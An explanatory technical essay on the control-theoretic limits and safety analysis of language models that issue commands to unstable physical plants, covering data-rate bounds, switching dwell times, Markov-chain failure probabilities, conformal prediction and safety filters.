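A few fixed actions generally cannot bring an unstable plant to rest on its target. If the reactor is 0.1 degrees too warm, HOLD lets the deviation grow and COOL overshoots to −0.89 degrees. At best, a controller can keep the temperature within a band. If it chooses COOL when the deviation is above 0.45 degrees, HEAT when it is below −0.45 and HOLD in between, the reactor stays within about 0.7 degrees of the target even under the worst disturbance.

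Two commands can be enough to keep the state of an unstable plant bounded. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, describe a plant with a growth factor of 1.5, a disturbance of up to 0.5 in either direction and only the commands +1.5 and −1.5. The controller always applies the command with the opposite sign to the state. If the state is between 0 and 2, growth and disturbance put it between −0.5 and 3.5, and the command of −1.5 brings it back to between −2 and 2. The same holds on the negative side, so a state that starts between −2 and 2 stays there.

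The number of available labels limits what a controller can do because each label carries only so much information. Suppose the temperature is known only to lie in an interval of width L. A minute later, the interval is 1.1L wide even without a disturbance. A label from a list of N can at best reveal which of N equal parts contains the temperature, which reduces the width to 1.1L/N. In general, for a plant with growth factor a and labels that carry R = log₂ N bits per step, the uncertainty shrinks only if

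R > log₂ a

This is the data-rate theorem. *Control Over Noisy Channels* (Tatikonda and Mitter, 2004) gives the version for plants with several growing quantities, where the minimum rate is the sum of the logarithms of all the growth factors. No controller can bring the plant to its target at a lower rate, but some controller can at a higher rate, provided that its commands can be as large as necessary.

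Stabilizing the reactor requires log₂ 1.1, or about 0.14 bits a minute, and three error-free labels carry 1.58 bits per call. This is enough unless the model answers too slowly. If calls are 12 minutes apart, the uncertainty grows by a factor of 3.1 between them, but three labels can reduce it by at most a factor of 3.

Meeting the condition doesn't ensure good control. From the argument of Sahai and Mitter, the narrowest band that a controller can guarantee has a width of

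(spread of the disturbance) / (1 − a/N)

One yes-or-no message every seven minutes carries 0.143 bits a minute, just above the reactor's minimum. But over seven minutes a temperature error grows by a factor of 1.95 and the disturbance adds a spread of 3.8 degrees, so the narrowest band in which the temperature can be held is 148 degrees wide. This is too wide, because recovery is guaranteed only when the reactor is within 8 degrees of its target.

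With three labels every minute, the formula gives a width of 0.63 degrees, or 0.32 degrees on either side of the setpoint. Reaching that limit would require weaker actions, with HEAT and COOL each changing the temperature by 0.232 degrees instead of one degree. At 0.32 degrees above the setpoint, constant COOL could then only just offset growth and the worst disturbance, with no spare cooling. The one-degree actions give a wider band but can bring the reactor back from almost 8 degrees away.

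### When labels can be wrong

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. Control theorists have studied errors mainly as noise on a communication channel between the sensor and the controller, and their results depend on whether the plant is disturbed and how stability is defined.

Tatikonda and Mitter show that, without a disturbance, the channel's Shannon capacity must be at least log₂ a. Shannon capacity is the highest rate at which messages can be sent with as small an error probability as desired, given long enough codes. If the channel only loses messages, and the sender learns which ones arrived, any capacity above log₂ a is enough. By this measure, the channel could lose 91% of the labels and the reactor could still settle at its target.

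A persistent disturbance, however small, makes the requirement far stricter. Matveev and Savkin prove in *Shannon Zero Error Capacity and the Problem of Almost Sure Observability* that state estimation then depends on the zero-error capacity, the highest rate at which messages can get through with no possibility of error. This capacity is zero if every message can be mistaken for every other. When the capacity is zero, as Boche, Böck and Deppe (2021) explain in *On the Semi-Decidability of Remote State Estimation and Stabilization*, the disturbances accumulate and eventually cause arbitrarily large errors in both estimation and control.

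Large errors might be tolerable if rare enough, so Sahai and Mitter ask instead whether the average deviation stays bounded. Suppose a plant's growth factor is 1.5 and its controller loses half its readings at random. The average deviation stays bounded because 1.5 × 0.5 is less than 1, but the average of its square grows without limit because 1.5² × 0.5 is 1.125, which is more than 1. Sahai and Mitter define "anytime capacity" to measure how quickly a channel must correct old errors for a given average to stay bounded.

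The same channel would be good enough for a passive observer. If another controller already keeps the plant stable, an observer that loses half the readings has a mean squared error of only half the plant's mean squared deviation. Unlike an observer's mistake, a controller's mistake affects the next state. A language model that reads a plant accurately while a conventional controller runs it could therefore still fail if the model took over.

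Tolerating rare large deviations also requires commands large enough to correct them. Sahai and Mitter show that if commands have a maximum size, the channel needs sufficient zero-error capacity, because the controller cannot correct a deviation that is too large. A finite list of labels always has a strongest command, so this limit applies. A label that goes straight to a heater also cannot be corrected afterwards, whereas a decoder can revise its reading of an old message. *Control Capacity* (2017) studies unreliable actuators and shows, similarly, that a plant can be stabilised in the strictest sense if and only if its "zero-error control capacity" is at least log a.

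### Why the reactor eventually escapes

We can reach the same conclusion for the reactor with simple arithmetic. Suppose that every minute, whatever has happened before, the model answers HEAT with probability at least p > 0. If we ignore the disturbance, the point of no return is 10 degrees on either side of the target.

1. Below −9.09 degrees, only HEAT can save the reactor. HOLD would multiply the deviation by 1.1 and take it past −10, and COOL would take it further.
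2. Each HEAT in that region increases the distance from −10 by 10%. A reactor that survives therefore always climbs back above −9.09.
3. From anywhere above −9.09, 33 HEAT labels in a row are enough to take the reactor past +10. Such a run has a probability of at least p³³.
4. If the run does not occur, the reactor either passes −10 or returns above −9.09 and faces the same risk again. The probability of surviving n such risks is at most (1 − p³³)ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows.

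The reactor therefore passes the point of no return with probability one. Better training can make p smaller, but the conclusion holds for any p above zero. Ordinary sampling satisfies the premise, because the formula that converts scores into probabilities never gives a label a probability of exactly zero. A context window has only finitely many possible contents, so p can be the lowest probability that any of them gives HEAT. The proof does not apply if the software always takes the top-scoring label, excludes unlikely ones, or blocks HEAT when the reactor is hot.

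In *Almost Sure Nonobservability and Unstabilizability of Unstable Noisy Linear Plants* (2005), Matveev and Savkin proved a more general result for controllers that sometimes receive no reading. If the chance of losing the next message never falls below some fixed positive value, arbitrarily long runs of losses will occur. During each run the plant has no feedback, so even a tiny disturbance grows. The deviation therefore eventually exceeds any limit, even if the controller has unlimited memory and can issue commands of any size. In the reactor, this happens even without a disturbance because the wrong labels themselves push the temperature away.

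But "eventually" can be a very long time. Starting from the target, eight HEAT labels in a row take the reactor to 11.4 degrees. If the model wrongly answers HEAT 5% of the time, independently each minute, the probability that it does so in all of eight given consecutive minutes is 0.05⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Such a run would occur about once in 50,000 years. This estimate depends heavily on independence. If one wrong HEAT made the next 90% likely, the probability would be 2.4%.

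Matveev and Savkin conclude that bounding every trajectory is too strong a requirement and that weaker notions of stability are more relevant. They mention bounding the average squared deviation, which allows rare large excursions. That would not help the reactor, which cannot return from beyond 10 degrees. It is more useful to estimate the probability that the reactor passes this limit within a stated time, such as a year of operation.

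The result of Culbertson and colleagues implies that conventional controllers face the same limit if the noise is unbounded. If the reactor's disturbance were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, one disturbance of 22 degrees would take it past +10 from anywhere within its limits, even under COOL. That is 110 standard deviations, so it will never happen in practice, but its probability is greater than zero. Engineers don't reject conventional controllers because of this, so eventual escape alone isn't a good reason to reject a language model. The objection is valid only if the risk of escape during the plant's working life is too high.

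### Switching between working controllers

Switching between controllers that each stabilise a system can make it unstable if its state consists of two or more quantities. This cannot happen to the reactor with linear controllers, because its state is a single number and every stabilising controller shrinks that number at every step.

Switching between controllers that each stabilise a plant can make it unstable. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, give a plant with two quantities and several stabilising controllers. In the long run, one of these, A, shrinks deviations by about half at each step when used alone, and another, B, by about a quarter. If the plant starts at (1, 0) and A is used at every step, the second quantity goes to −3.20, then 1.54, then −0.76, and keeps shrinking toward zero. If A and B alternate, its value after each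 use of A is −3.20, then 3.78, then −4.47, so the deviation grows by 18% every two steps. This happens because A reduces the first quantity by pushing the second far from zero, and B takes over before A can bring the second one back.

The remedy is to make each controller stay in charge for a minimum time, the dwell time. For linear controllers that each stabilise the plant, *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, states that some dwell time is always long enough. The reason is that under a stabilising controller

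|x(k)| ≤ κ rᵏ |x(0)|

where r is below 1 and κ allows for an initial overshoot. Switching is dangerous because each new controller can overshoot again. If every controller stays for τ steps, with τ large enough that κr^τ is below 1, the deviation is smaller at each switch than at the one before. Nakamura and colleagues use κ = 5.2 and r = 0.78, for which seven steps suffice.

In their system, a learning algorithm proposes a controller at every step, and a separate timer blocks the proposal until the dwell time has passed. They prove that the state stays bounded for any sequence of proposals. The algorithm was not a language model, but the proof would also cover one because it does not depend on how the proposals are generated. It does require a bounded disturbance and known values of κ and r for every controller.

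The bound can be very loose. For a plant that starts on target with a disturbance of up to 0.2, the formula gives a bound of 289 at the minimum dwell time of seven steps. Doubling the dwell time to 14 steps reduces the bound to 34. In the paper's simulations, when the costs favoured frequent switches between A and B, the state stayed small with the timer and grew much larger without it.

*A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) traces dwell time to Morse and Hespanha, who also developed a more flexible version, average dwell time, which allows a few switches in quick succession as long as switches are rare enough on average. Du and Chan report that few researchers have analysed stability when a language model triggers the switches, and they recommend using the theory of switched systems to do so. Eslami and Yu have begun this analysis.

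### Eslami and Yu's stability budget

In Eslami and Yu's five-level scheme, a model that issues HEAT and COOL commands under a fixed policy is at level 1, and one that selects controllers is at level 3.

Their Theorem 1 covers a system that switches controllers and also adapts their parameters. Each controller has its own Lyapunov function V, and three constants describe how these functions behave:

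- With fixed parameters, V decays at a rate of at least γ.
- Adaptation slows the decay by at most Lρ, where ρ is the maximum speed at which the parameters change and L measures how sensitive V is to them.
- At a switch, the new controller's V is at most ν times the old one's.

If switches are on average τ_a seconds apart, there are about T/τ_a of them in T seconds. V therefore changes by a factor of at most

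ν^(T/τ_a) × exp(−(γ − Lρ)T)

apart from a constant that allows for early switches. This factor shrinks to zero if

τ_a > ln ν / (γ − Lρ)

which requires γ to be greater than Lρ. Faster adaptation therefore requires slower switching. In their simulated example, γ is 0.609 per second and ν is 2.2, so without adaptation or delay the threshold is 1.30 seconds. In that time V falls by a factor of 2.2, which just cancels the increase at the next switch.

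In the paper's second theorem, stability requires γ to exceed the combined effect of all the sources of instability. The levels are cumulative, so a system at level 5 can be subject to every destabilizing effect in the table.

| Level | What the AI may change during operation | Cost to the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Delay: β × total delay |
| 2 | Controller parameters and memory | Adaptation: Lρ |
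| 3 | Which controller or tool is in use | Switching: ln ν / τ_a |
| 4 | How the components are connected, for example by adding a state estimator | Reconfiguration: a similar term with its own ν and τ_a |
| 5 | The goal | Goal changes: their maximum speed × the sensitivity of V to them |

Eslami and Yu simulated two cases. With slow adaptation, four seconds between switches and a delay of 0.03 seconds, the margin was

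0.609 − 0.120 − 0.075 − 0.197 = +0.217

and the plant converged to its target. With fast adaptation, 0.4 seconds between switches and a delay of 0.2 seconds, it was

0.609 − 2.800 − 0.500 − 1.971 = −4.662

and the plant diverged.

These cases illustrate the budget but hardly test it. In the unstable case, adaptation alone uses more than four times the budget, so the result doesn't show how much switching or delay contributed. The paper also describes the sign of the margin as a reliable early indicator of instability, but the theorem guarantees stability when the margin is positive and doesn't rule it out when the margin is negative.

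The threshold of 1.30 seconds is also uncertain. The paper puts the observed boundary near 1.2 seconds in one place and 1.35 in another. A boundary of 1.35 would mean some cases above the threshold were unstable, which the theorem rules out if its constants are right. But the paper estimates the constants from the eigenvalues of the two modes, which give the long-run decay rate but not the overshoot. The estimate of γ also omits a feedback term that acts after the delay. When the delay is zero, including this term cuts the slower mode's decay rate from 0.61 to 0.10 per second. The near match between the predicted and observed boundaries is therefore weak evidence for the constants.

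The "agent" in the simulations was a rule, not a language model, and it chose a mode according to the sign of one state variable. The constants are hard to bound for a language model that adapts parameters or rewrites goals, because they then depend on how fast it does so. This difficulty matters much less if the model only selects from a fixed list of controllers, because γ and ν then describe the plant and the controllers, which engineers can analyse, and a timer can enforce τ_a.

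### Enforcing the wait

Engineers can also enforce a dwell time through hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for switching in each direction. Eslami and Yu consider a rule that switches to controller 1 when a score rises to h and to controller 2 when it falls to −h. If the score can change by at most M per second, at least 2h/M seconds must pass between switches. With h = 1 and M = 1, that minimum is 2 seconds, which is longer than the dwell-time threshold of 1.30 seconds.

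This works well if the score is a physical measurement, such as a temperature that cannot change quickly. It gives no guarantee if the score comes from a language model, because a small change in the prompt could move it from −1 to 1 in a single call. A timer is safer because it doesn't depend on how the score changes.

A timer also locks in the model's wrong choices. If every mode is stable, this is usually tolerable because the plant still moves towards its target until the model can choose again, though it may respond slowly or waste energy. If the chosen mode is unstable, the timer keeps the plant in it while the deviation grows.

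Holding actuator commands on a timer can be disastrous. If the software held each of the reactor's labels for eight minutes, a single wrong HEAT at the target temperature would push the reactor past the point of no return. At an error rate of 5%, the probability of eight minutes of wrong heating, starting at the target, would rise from 4 × 10⁻¹¹ to 5%.

An unstable mode is sometimes unavoidable, for example when a controller has to be switched off for maintenance. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* shows that a plant can spend most of its time in unstable modes and still be stable overall. Suppose the reactor's deviation shrinks by 20% a minute under a conventional controller and grows by 10% a minute when the controller is off. Without a disturbance, the deviation still shrinks in the long run if the controller is off for less than 70% of the time. A minimum dwell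 time alone cannot ensure this, because the model could keep choosing OFF. Each stay in an unstable mode also needs a maximum length, and enough time under a stabilising controller must follow it.

Engineers can also let the software switch to a trusted fallback controller without waiting for the timer. This can produce two switches in quick succession, which the average dwell-time condition permits if the fallback then stays active for long enough. With the constants from the simulated example, and no adaptation or delay, that would be at least 2.6 seconds, twice the usual threshold.

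## Failure probabilities computed from measured error rates

Engineers can calculate the probability that the reactor escapes within a year if they know how often the language model gives each label at each temperature. They can do this without knowing why the model gives a particular label, such as HEAT at 3 degrees.

### From an error table to a Markov chain

The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the plant's state into cells, such as bands of temperature one degree wide.
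2. Measure the model's confusion matrix, with one row per cell and one column per label.
3. For each cell and label, use the plant model and the controller's rules to find the next cell, and add the label's probability to the probability of that move.
4. Compute the probability of reaching a forbidden cell within a chosen time.

Step 3 produces a Markov chain, in which the next cell depends only on the present one, with fixed probabilities:

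P(i → j) = sum of P(label | i) over all labels that take the plant from cell i to cell j

This calculation goes from the state to the label and then to the next state, whereas a Bayesian filter uses the same matrix to infer the state from a label. Standard software can do step 4. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, which also accepts ranges in place of exact probabilities.

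In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) worked out the construction for a simulated car that must stop beside a pavement if a pedestrian is standing there. At every step, a classifier labels the scene "pedestrian", "object" or "empty", and the controller treats the label as true. When a pedestrian is present, the classifier outputs "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "object" with probability 2/15 and "empty" with probability 3/15.

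At its top speed, the car can stop in time only if it brakes at all ten steps. Both "pedestrian" and "object" make it brake, so each of the first nine labels can be either, but the last must be "pedestrian". The probability of stopping is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%. (The paper gives 0.895, evidently a misplaced decimal point.) At lower speeds, the car has more chances to recover from a wrong label. Tuning the classifier to miss fewer pedestrians also makes the car stop unnecessarily more often, so no setting satisfies every requirement.

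Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the idea to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. They divided position into five cells and heading into three, and filled in the matrices from 11,108 test images. They then computed the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. A calculation over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

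The calculation is fast because its size depends on the number of cells and labels, not on the network's size. The method is attractive for language models for this reason and because it needs only their inputs and outputs.

### A plant with four levels

An invented plant shows how much the failure probability depends on the details of the table. Level 0 is normal operation and level 3 is an automatic shutdown, called a trip. The language model gives a label once a minute. A correct label moves the plant down one level, or keeps it at level 0, and a wrong label moves it up one level. Suppose 2% of labels are wrong at every level and the errors are independent.

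Let h₀, h₁ and h₂ be the mean number of minutes before a trip from each level. Then

h₀ = 1 + 0.98h₀ + 0.02h₁

h₁ = 1 + 0.98h₀ + 0.02h₂

h₂ = 1 + 0.98h₁

which gives h₀ = 125,100 minutes, or 87 days. The probability of a trip is about 1.1% in the first day and 29% in the first thirty.

We can also get this figure from the fundamental matrix (I − Q)⁻¹, where Q contains the probabilities of moves among levels 0, 1 and 2. Its first row gives the expected time at each level before the trip: 122,550 minutes at level 0, 2,500 at level 1 and 50 at level 2. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses the same matrix to compute the reliability of language-model agents.

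| Errors | Average error rate | Mean time to trip |
|---|---|---|
| 2% at every level, independent | 2.0% | 125,100 minutes (87 days) |
| 20% at level 2, 2% elsewhere, independent | 2.0% | 12,555 minutes (9 days) |
| 3.8% at every level, independent | 3.8% | 17,628 minutes (12 days) |
| 2% after a right label, 50% after a wrong one | 3.8% | 205 minutes (3.4 hours) |
| 1% after a right label, 50% after a wrong one | 2.0% | 397 minutes (6.6 hours) |

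Raising the error rate at level 2 alone to 20% shortens the mean time to trip by a factor of ten. The average error rate rises by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, because the plant is at level 2 for only one minute in 2,500. If errors cluster while the average rate stays at 2%, the mean time to trip falls even more, from 87 days to less than seven hours, because three errors in a row trip the plant.

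Clustered errors do not always make a system less safe. In Badithela and colleagues' example, a car at top speed needs ten suitable labels in a row to stop. If the classifier labelled the pedestrian once and kept that label throughout the approach, the car would stop with probability 67% instead of 9%. Assuming independent errors can therefore overstate or understate the risk, depending on whether failure takes one error or several.

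### Too few samples in rare states

A log of 10,000 minutes of normal operation would contain about four minutes at level 2. If the model's error rate at that level were 20%, it would label all four minutes correctly with probability 41%, and the engineer might well enter an error rate of zero in the table.

TaxiNet was less accurate near the edges of the taxiway than on the centre line. In Păsăreanu and colleagues' data, the network put the aircraft in the right cell for 84% of the 4,084 images on the centre line. In the outermost cells, next to the edges of the taxiway, it was right for 25% of 398 images on one side and 36% of 629 on the other. They attribute the difference to training mostly on scenes with the aircraft on the centre line. The overall accuracy for position, 62%, overstates accuracy in the outermost cells, where an error is most likely to cause a failure.

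As with rare pump faults, deliberate tests give more useful data. Suppose an engineer tests the language model 200 times at level 2 and finds four errors. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 5%. Even if the error rates at the other levels are known exactly, the mean time to trip could be between five weeks and ten months.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the failure probability, but the calculation was too slow to get beyond four steps in two hours. They also left out moves that never occurred in the data. For instance, none of 2,101 images with the aircraft turned one way received the label for the other way, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to 0.14%.

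In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) put a confidence interval on each probability and have the software use the worst values within the intervals. This gives a lower bound on the probability of success that holds with a stated confidence in the data. They tested the method on a simulated agent that walks across a square area towards a target whose position it can only estimate. With the area divided into 576 cells and 200 estimates from each, the guaranteed probability of success from the far corner was 69%. All the simulated runs under normal conditions succeeded, in four sets of 1,000, so the bound is very cautious.

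As written, the algorithm produces intervals that are too narrow to guarantee the complete model, because it allows a 5% chance of error in each cell rather than 5% across the whole table. With 576 cells, as many as 29 of the intervals could be wrong on average.

Peper and colleagues also check whether an old table still applies in new conditions. For each cell, they use fresh data to compute the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals, then take the median over all cells. This score was between 0.65 and 0.78 in unchanged conditions and zero in ten environments with a large added bias. They excluded smaller biases, which they could not classify with confidence. The score would also hardly move if a change affected fewer than half the cells, such as a model update that raised the error rate at level 2 alone.

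### Context history and prompt wording

When the prompt contains the model's earlier labels, one error can make another more likely. The next level then depends on those labels as well as the present level, so the chain is no longer Markov.

Adding the missing information to the state can fix this. In the four-level plant, it is enough to record whether the last label was wrong, and the table's figures of 205 and 397 minutes were computed that way. Longer memories soon require far more testing. If the prompt shows the last five labels and each label has three possible values, each cell splits into 243. A plant with 20 temperature cells would then have 4,860 rows, and testing each row 200 times would take nearly a million calls. Starting a fresh prompt every minute avoids the problem, but the model then cannot detect trends.

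Engineers can test whether the state contains enough history. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* compares a chain whose next state depends only on the present state with one whose next state also depends on the previous state. This comparison detected the missing history in all 15 synthetic sets of records generated with the longer memory, while a test based only on the duration of successful runs detected it in none. A chain can therefore reproduce the observed finishing times and still have the wrong structure.

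Recording past labels does not help much when errors share a cause that lasts for hours. Suppose an operator's note stays in the prompt for an eight-hour shift. In 19 shifts out of 20 the wording is harmless and the error rate is 0.5%, but in the other one the wording raises the rate to 30.5%. The average is still 2%, so a table of averages would again give 87 days. But the plant trips about 42 minutes into a bad shift, on average, and a bad shift comes about once a week.

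*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) measures a separate table of error rates for each such condition. TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. For an aircraft that probably starts on the line and pointing straight ahead, the worst-case probability of failure over 40 steps was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. A single pooled table gave 31%, because it treats the light as if it changed at random at every step.

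Their method also works when conditions change in an unknown order. If the probability of failure in each period is at most ε, and each period leaves the plant in a condition for which that bound still holds, then the probability of failure over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For a language model, the separate tables could each cover a different prompt template, model version or language. This works if engineers can list the conditions in advance. Nobody can list every way an operator might word a note, which is another reason to keep free text out of the prompt.

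### Cells that are too wide

Even a model with no memory can break the Markov property if the cells are too wide. In the reactor without disturbances, for example, one cell might cover deviations from 4 to 5 degrees. A reactor that drifts up into this cell under HOLD arrives between 4.0 and 4.4 degrees, so it is still there after another HOLD. A reactor that cools into the cell from above arrives between 4.5 and 5.0 degrees, and a HOLD nearly always takes it back above 5. Both reactors are in the same cell with the same label, but what happens next depends on where they came from.

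Narrower cells reduce this error. Peper and colleagues take the safer approach of finding every cell that the plant could reach from anywhere in the present one and assuming the worst case. If the cells are wide, though, this makes the guarantee far too pessimistic. In their walking task, the guaranteed probability of success was 4% with cells one unit wide, 70% at three quarters of a unit and 99.98% at half a unit. (Their main result for half-unit cells was the 69% above, so the settings evidently differed.) Narrower cells also need more data, because halving the width in two dimensions quadruples the number of cells to sample.

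### Language models so far

Nobody appears to have published the full calculation for a language model, with error rates measured in each cell and combined with a plant model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from August 2026, found only one study of probabilistic safety among those it included, and none that applied this kind of software to the plans of language-model agents.

The closest work is *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* by Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025). They gave five small open models a fresh description of the state at each step of three simple games and fixed the random seed, so each state always produced the same action. Their tool prompts the model for an action in every reachable state, builds the Markov chain and computes the exact probability of failure. All the randomness comes from the game, so the calculation uses no confusion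 matrix.

In one game, the player crosses a frozen lake of 16 squares and slips sideways two thirds of the time. Four of the five models fell into the water with a probability of 96% to 98%, compared with 18% for a conventional learned controller. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell in, but it could reach only four squares, so it never got to the goal. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the method would work just as well with a better model.

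Gross and colleagues could not analyse random outputs because their software did not provide the model's token probabilities. When a supplier does provide them, the calculation is easy for the reactor with fresh prompts. One call for each of the 201 possible readings gives the probabilities of HEAT, HOLD and COOL, apart from small rounding effects. Rare states need no extra samples, and errors are independent from minute to minute because each output is drawn independently. The calculation becomes difficult again when the prompt contains text that varies.

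*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain from recorded runs of household agents and self-driving cars. It intervenes when the predicted probability of staying safe falls too low. Prompting the household agents again at such moments cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. But the chain describes the agent and its surroundings together, so a change in either requires new recordings. An engineer with a separate confusion matrix could replace the heater and update only the plant model. *ProbGuard* is the only probabilistic study in the survey. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) also builds Markov chains, but they describe the text a language model writes, with no plant in the loop.

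### Conformal prediction

A controller could also act only when the right label is clear and otherwise ask a person. Conformal prediction tells it when to ask. It replaces the single label with a set of labels C(x), chosen so that

P(right label is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate the engineer will accept. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The engineer collects n calibration cases with known right labels and gives each a score, such as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right label. The threshold q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores are in increasing order. For a new case, the set contains every label whose score is at most q.

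With 99 cases and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. Suppose q is 0.9. The set then contains every label with a probability of at least 0.1. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.80 to COOL, 0.15 to HOLD and 0.05 to HEAT, the set contains COOL and HOLD, and the controller asks for help. If COOL has a probability of 0.97, the set contains only COOL, and the controller acts.

The guarantee requires only that the calibration cases and the new case be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank, so it is among the 90 smallest of 100 scores with a probability of at least 90%. The model's probabilities need not be accurate, but a poorly calibrated model produces larger sets and more requests for help.

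*Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren et al., 2023) applied conformal prediction to robot planning. A language model narrows the possible next actions to a set, and the robot asks a person whenever the set contains more than one. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a method for fine-tuning such planners, calibrates on whole missions. It treats a plan as a series of multiple-choice questions and scores each mission by the worst error at any step. With probability 1 − α, every set in a new mission contains the right action. If every set does and the person chooses correctly, the robot follows the right plan and receives the same prompts as it would have in calibration.

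The guarantee is weaker than it looks for a controller that decides once a minute, because it averages over all cases. In the four-level plant, the prediction sets could omit the right label every time the plant reached level 2 and still have 99.96% coverage. Ruling this out by coverage alone would require α below 0.04%, and so at least 2,500 calibration cases. Calibrating each level separately would be more efficient.

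### When the model's actions change what it sees

An error bound from testing or a coverage guarantee can fail because the model's own mistakes take the plant to untested states. For example, if engineers calibrate a language model while a conventional controller keeps a reactor near its target, and then let the model take over, the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) describes the same problem for controllers that predict the movements of other agents.

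Asking for help adds a further bias. When the prediction set contains several labels, a person supplies the right one and the case can join the calibration data. When it contains a single label, the controller acts without asking, and often nobody finds out whether it was right, so confident mistakes go unrecorded. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) points out that the usual adaptive methods cannot detect this selection because the data they learn from already reflect it.

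One correction gives more weight to the calibration cases that the new controller is more likely to meet. According to *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), this restores the guarantee for a changed mix of inputs if the weights are known. Suppose that 4 of 10,000 calibration cases came from level 2, and that the new controller spends a hundred times as long at that level. Each of the four cases gets about a hundred times as much weight, so the threshold depends heavily on very few cases. If no calibration cases came from level 2, weighting could not help. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that the weights are hard to compute when the input has many dimensions, as a page of text does. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that weighting also does not account for the dependence between successive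 observations unless the method models it explicitly.

Other methods widen the sets to allow for the change. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC* divides the states into regions and adds an allowance based on each region's size and a Lipschitz constant. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) recalibrates after each change of controller and bounds how far the next change can shift the scores. Both methods need a limit on how strongly the system reacts, which is hard to supply for a language model that reads text.

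Adaptive methods avoid such assumptions by adjusting the threshold after each hit or miss. However, their guarantee may cover only the long-run average, as *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes of one recent method. An average miss rate of 1% allows about 14 misses a day in the reactor, and eight of them could come in a row. If each resulted in HEAT, they would take the reactor from its target past the point of no return.

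Engineers can at least detect when the distribution has changed. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a running test that compares each new case with earlier ones and accumulates evidence of such a change. An alarm from the test could trigger a switch to a conventional controller while engineers collect new data.

Engineers can also treat a complete run as the unit of calibration. If every run starts in the same way and uses the same software, whole runs are exchangeable even though the minutes within them are not. The calibration runs must use the final loop, including its rule for requesting help. If the engineers later change that rule's threshold, they need new runs, because the controller will request help at different moments and the plant will visit different states.

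## Safety filters that limit what the model's output can do

A safety filter uses only a model of the plant to check each command from the language model, and replaces any command that could take the state out of a safe set. Its guarantee is therefore the same however good or bad the language model is, even if the commands are random, and unlike a calculated failure probability, it doesn't depend on measurements of the language model.

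### Invariant sets

A plant can be within its limits now and still be unable to stay there. Suppose the reactor's equipment fails at 9 degrees above the target. From 8.9 degrees, under the worst disturbance, the temperature rises to 8.99 after one minute of COOL and 9.09 after two. To be sure of staying within the limit for one minute of COOL, the reactor must start at or below 8.91 degrees. For two minutes it must start at or below 8.83, and this maximum approaches 8 as the number of minutes grows. The filter therefore has to keep the reactor within 8 degrees of the target, not 9.

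A set is forward invariant under a given controller if the state, once inside, never leaves. A filter can choose the input, so it needs a slightly different property, control invariance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) defines a set as control invariant if every state in it has a permitted input that keeps the next state in the set. If there are disturbances, that input must keep the next state in the set for all of them. In the reactor, the largest such set is |x| ≤ 8.

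The filter's rules follow from requiring the next deviation to be at most 8 under the worst disturbance:

HEAT: 1.1x + 1 + 0.2 ≤ 8, so x ≤ 6.18

HOLD: 1.1x + 0.2 ≤ 8, so x ≤ 7.09

COOL: 1.1x − 1 + 0.2 ≤ 8, so x ≤ 8

The filter blocks HEAT above 6.18 degrees and forces COOL above 7.09. It also blocks COOL below −6.18 and forces HEAT below −7.09. At least one label is always permitted, and every permitted label keeps the reactor in the set, so a reactor that starts within 8 degrees stays there.

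Without a filter, a language model that outputs HEAT with any fixed probability eventually drives the reactor past the point of no return. With the filter, this never happens, even if the model outputs HEAT every minute. Although the language model issues commands directly here, the safety guarantee is as reliable as the filter's plant model. Du and Chan argue that guarantees weaken as a language model gets closer to the fast control loop, which is true of a language model without a filter.

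### Control barrier functions

For plants with many quantities, engineers usually describe the safe set as the states where a control barrier function b(x) is not negative. This is the same tool as for a language model's hidden states, but here x is physical and engineers can write down its limits. In discrete time, the filter accepts a command only if

b(x(k+1)) − b(x(k)) ≥ −α(b(x(k)))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r.

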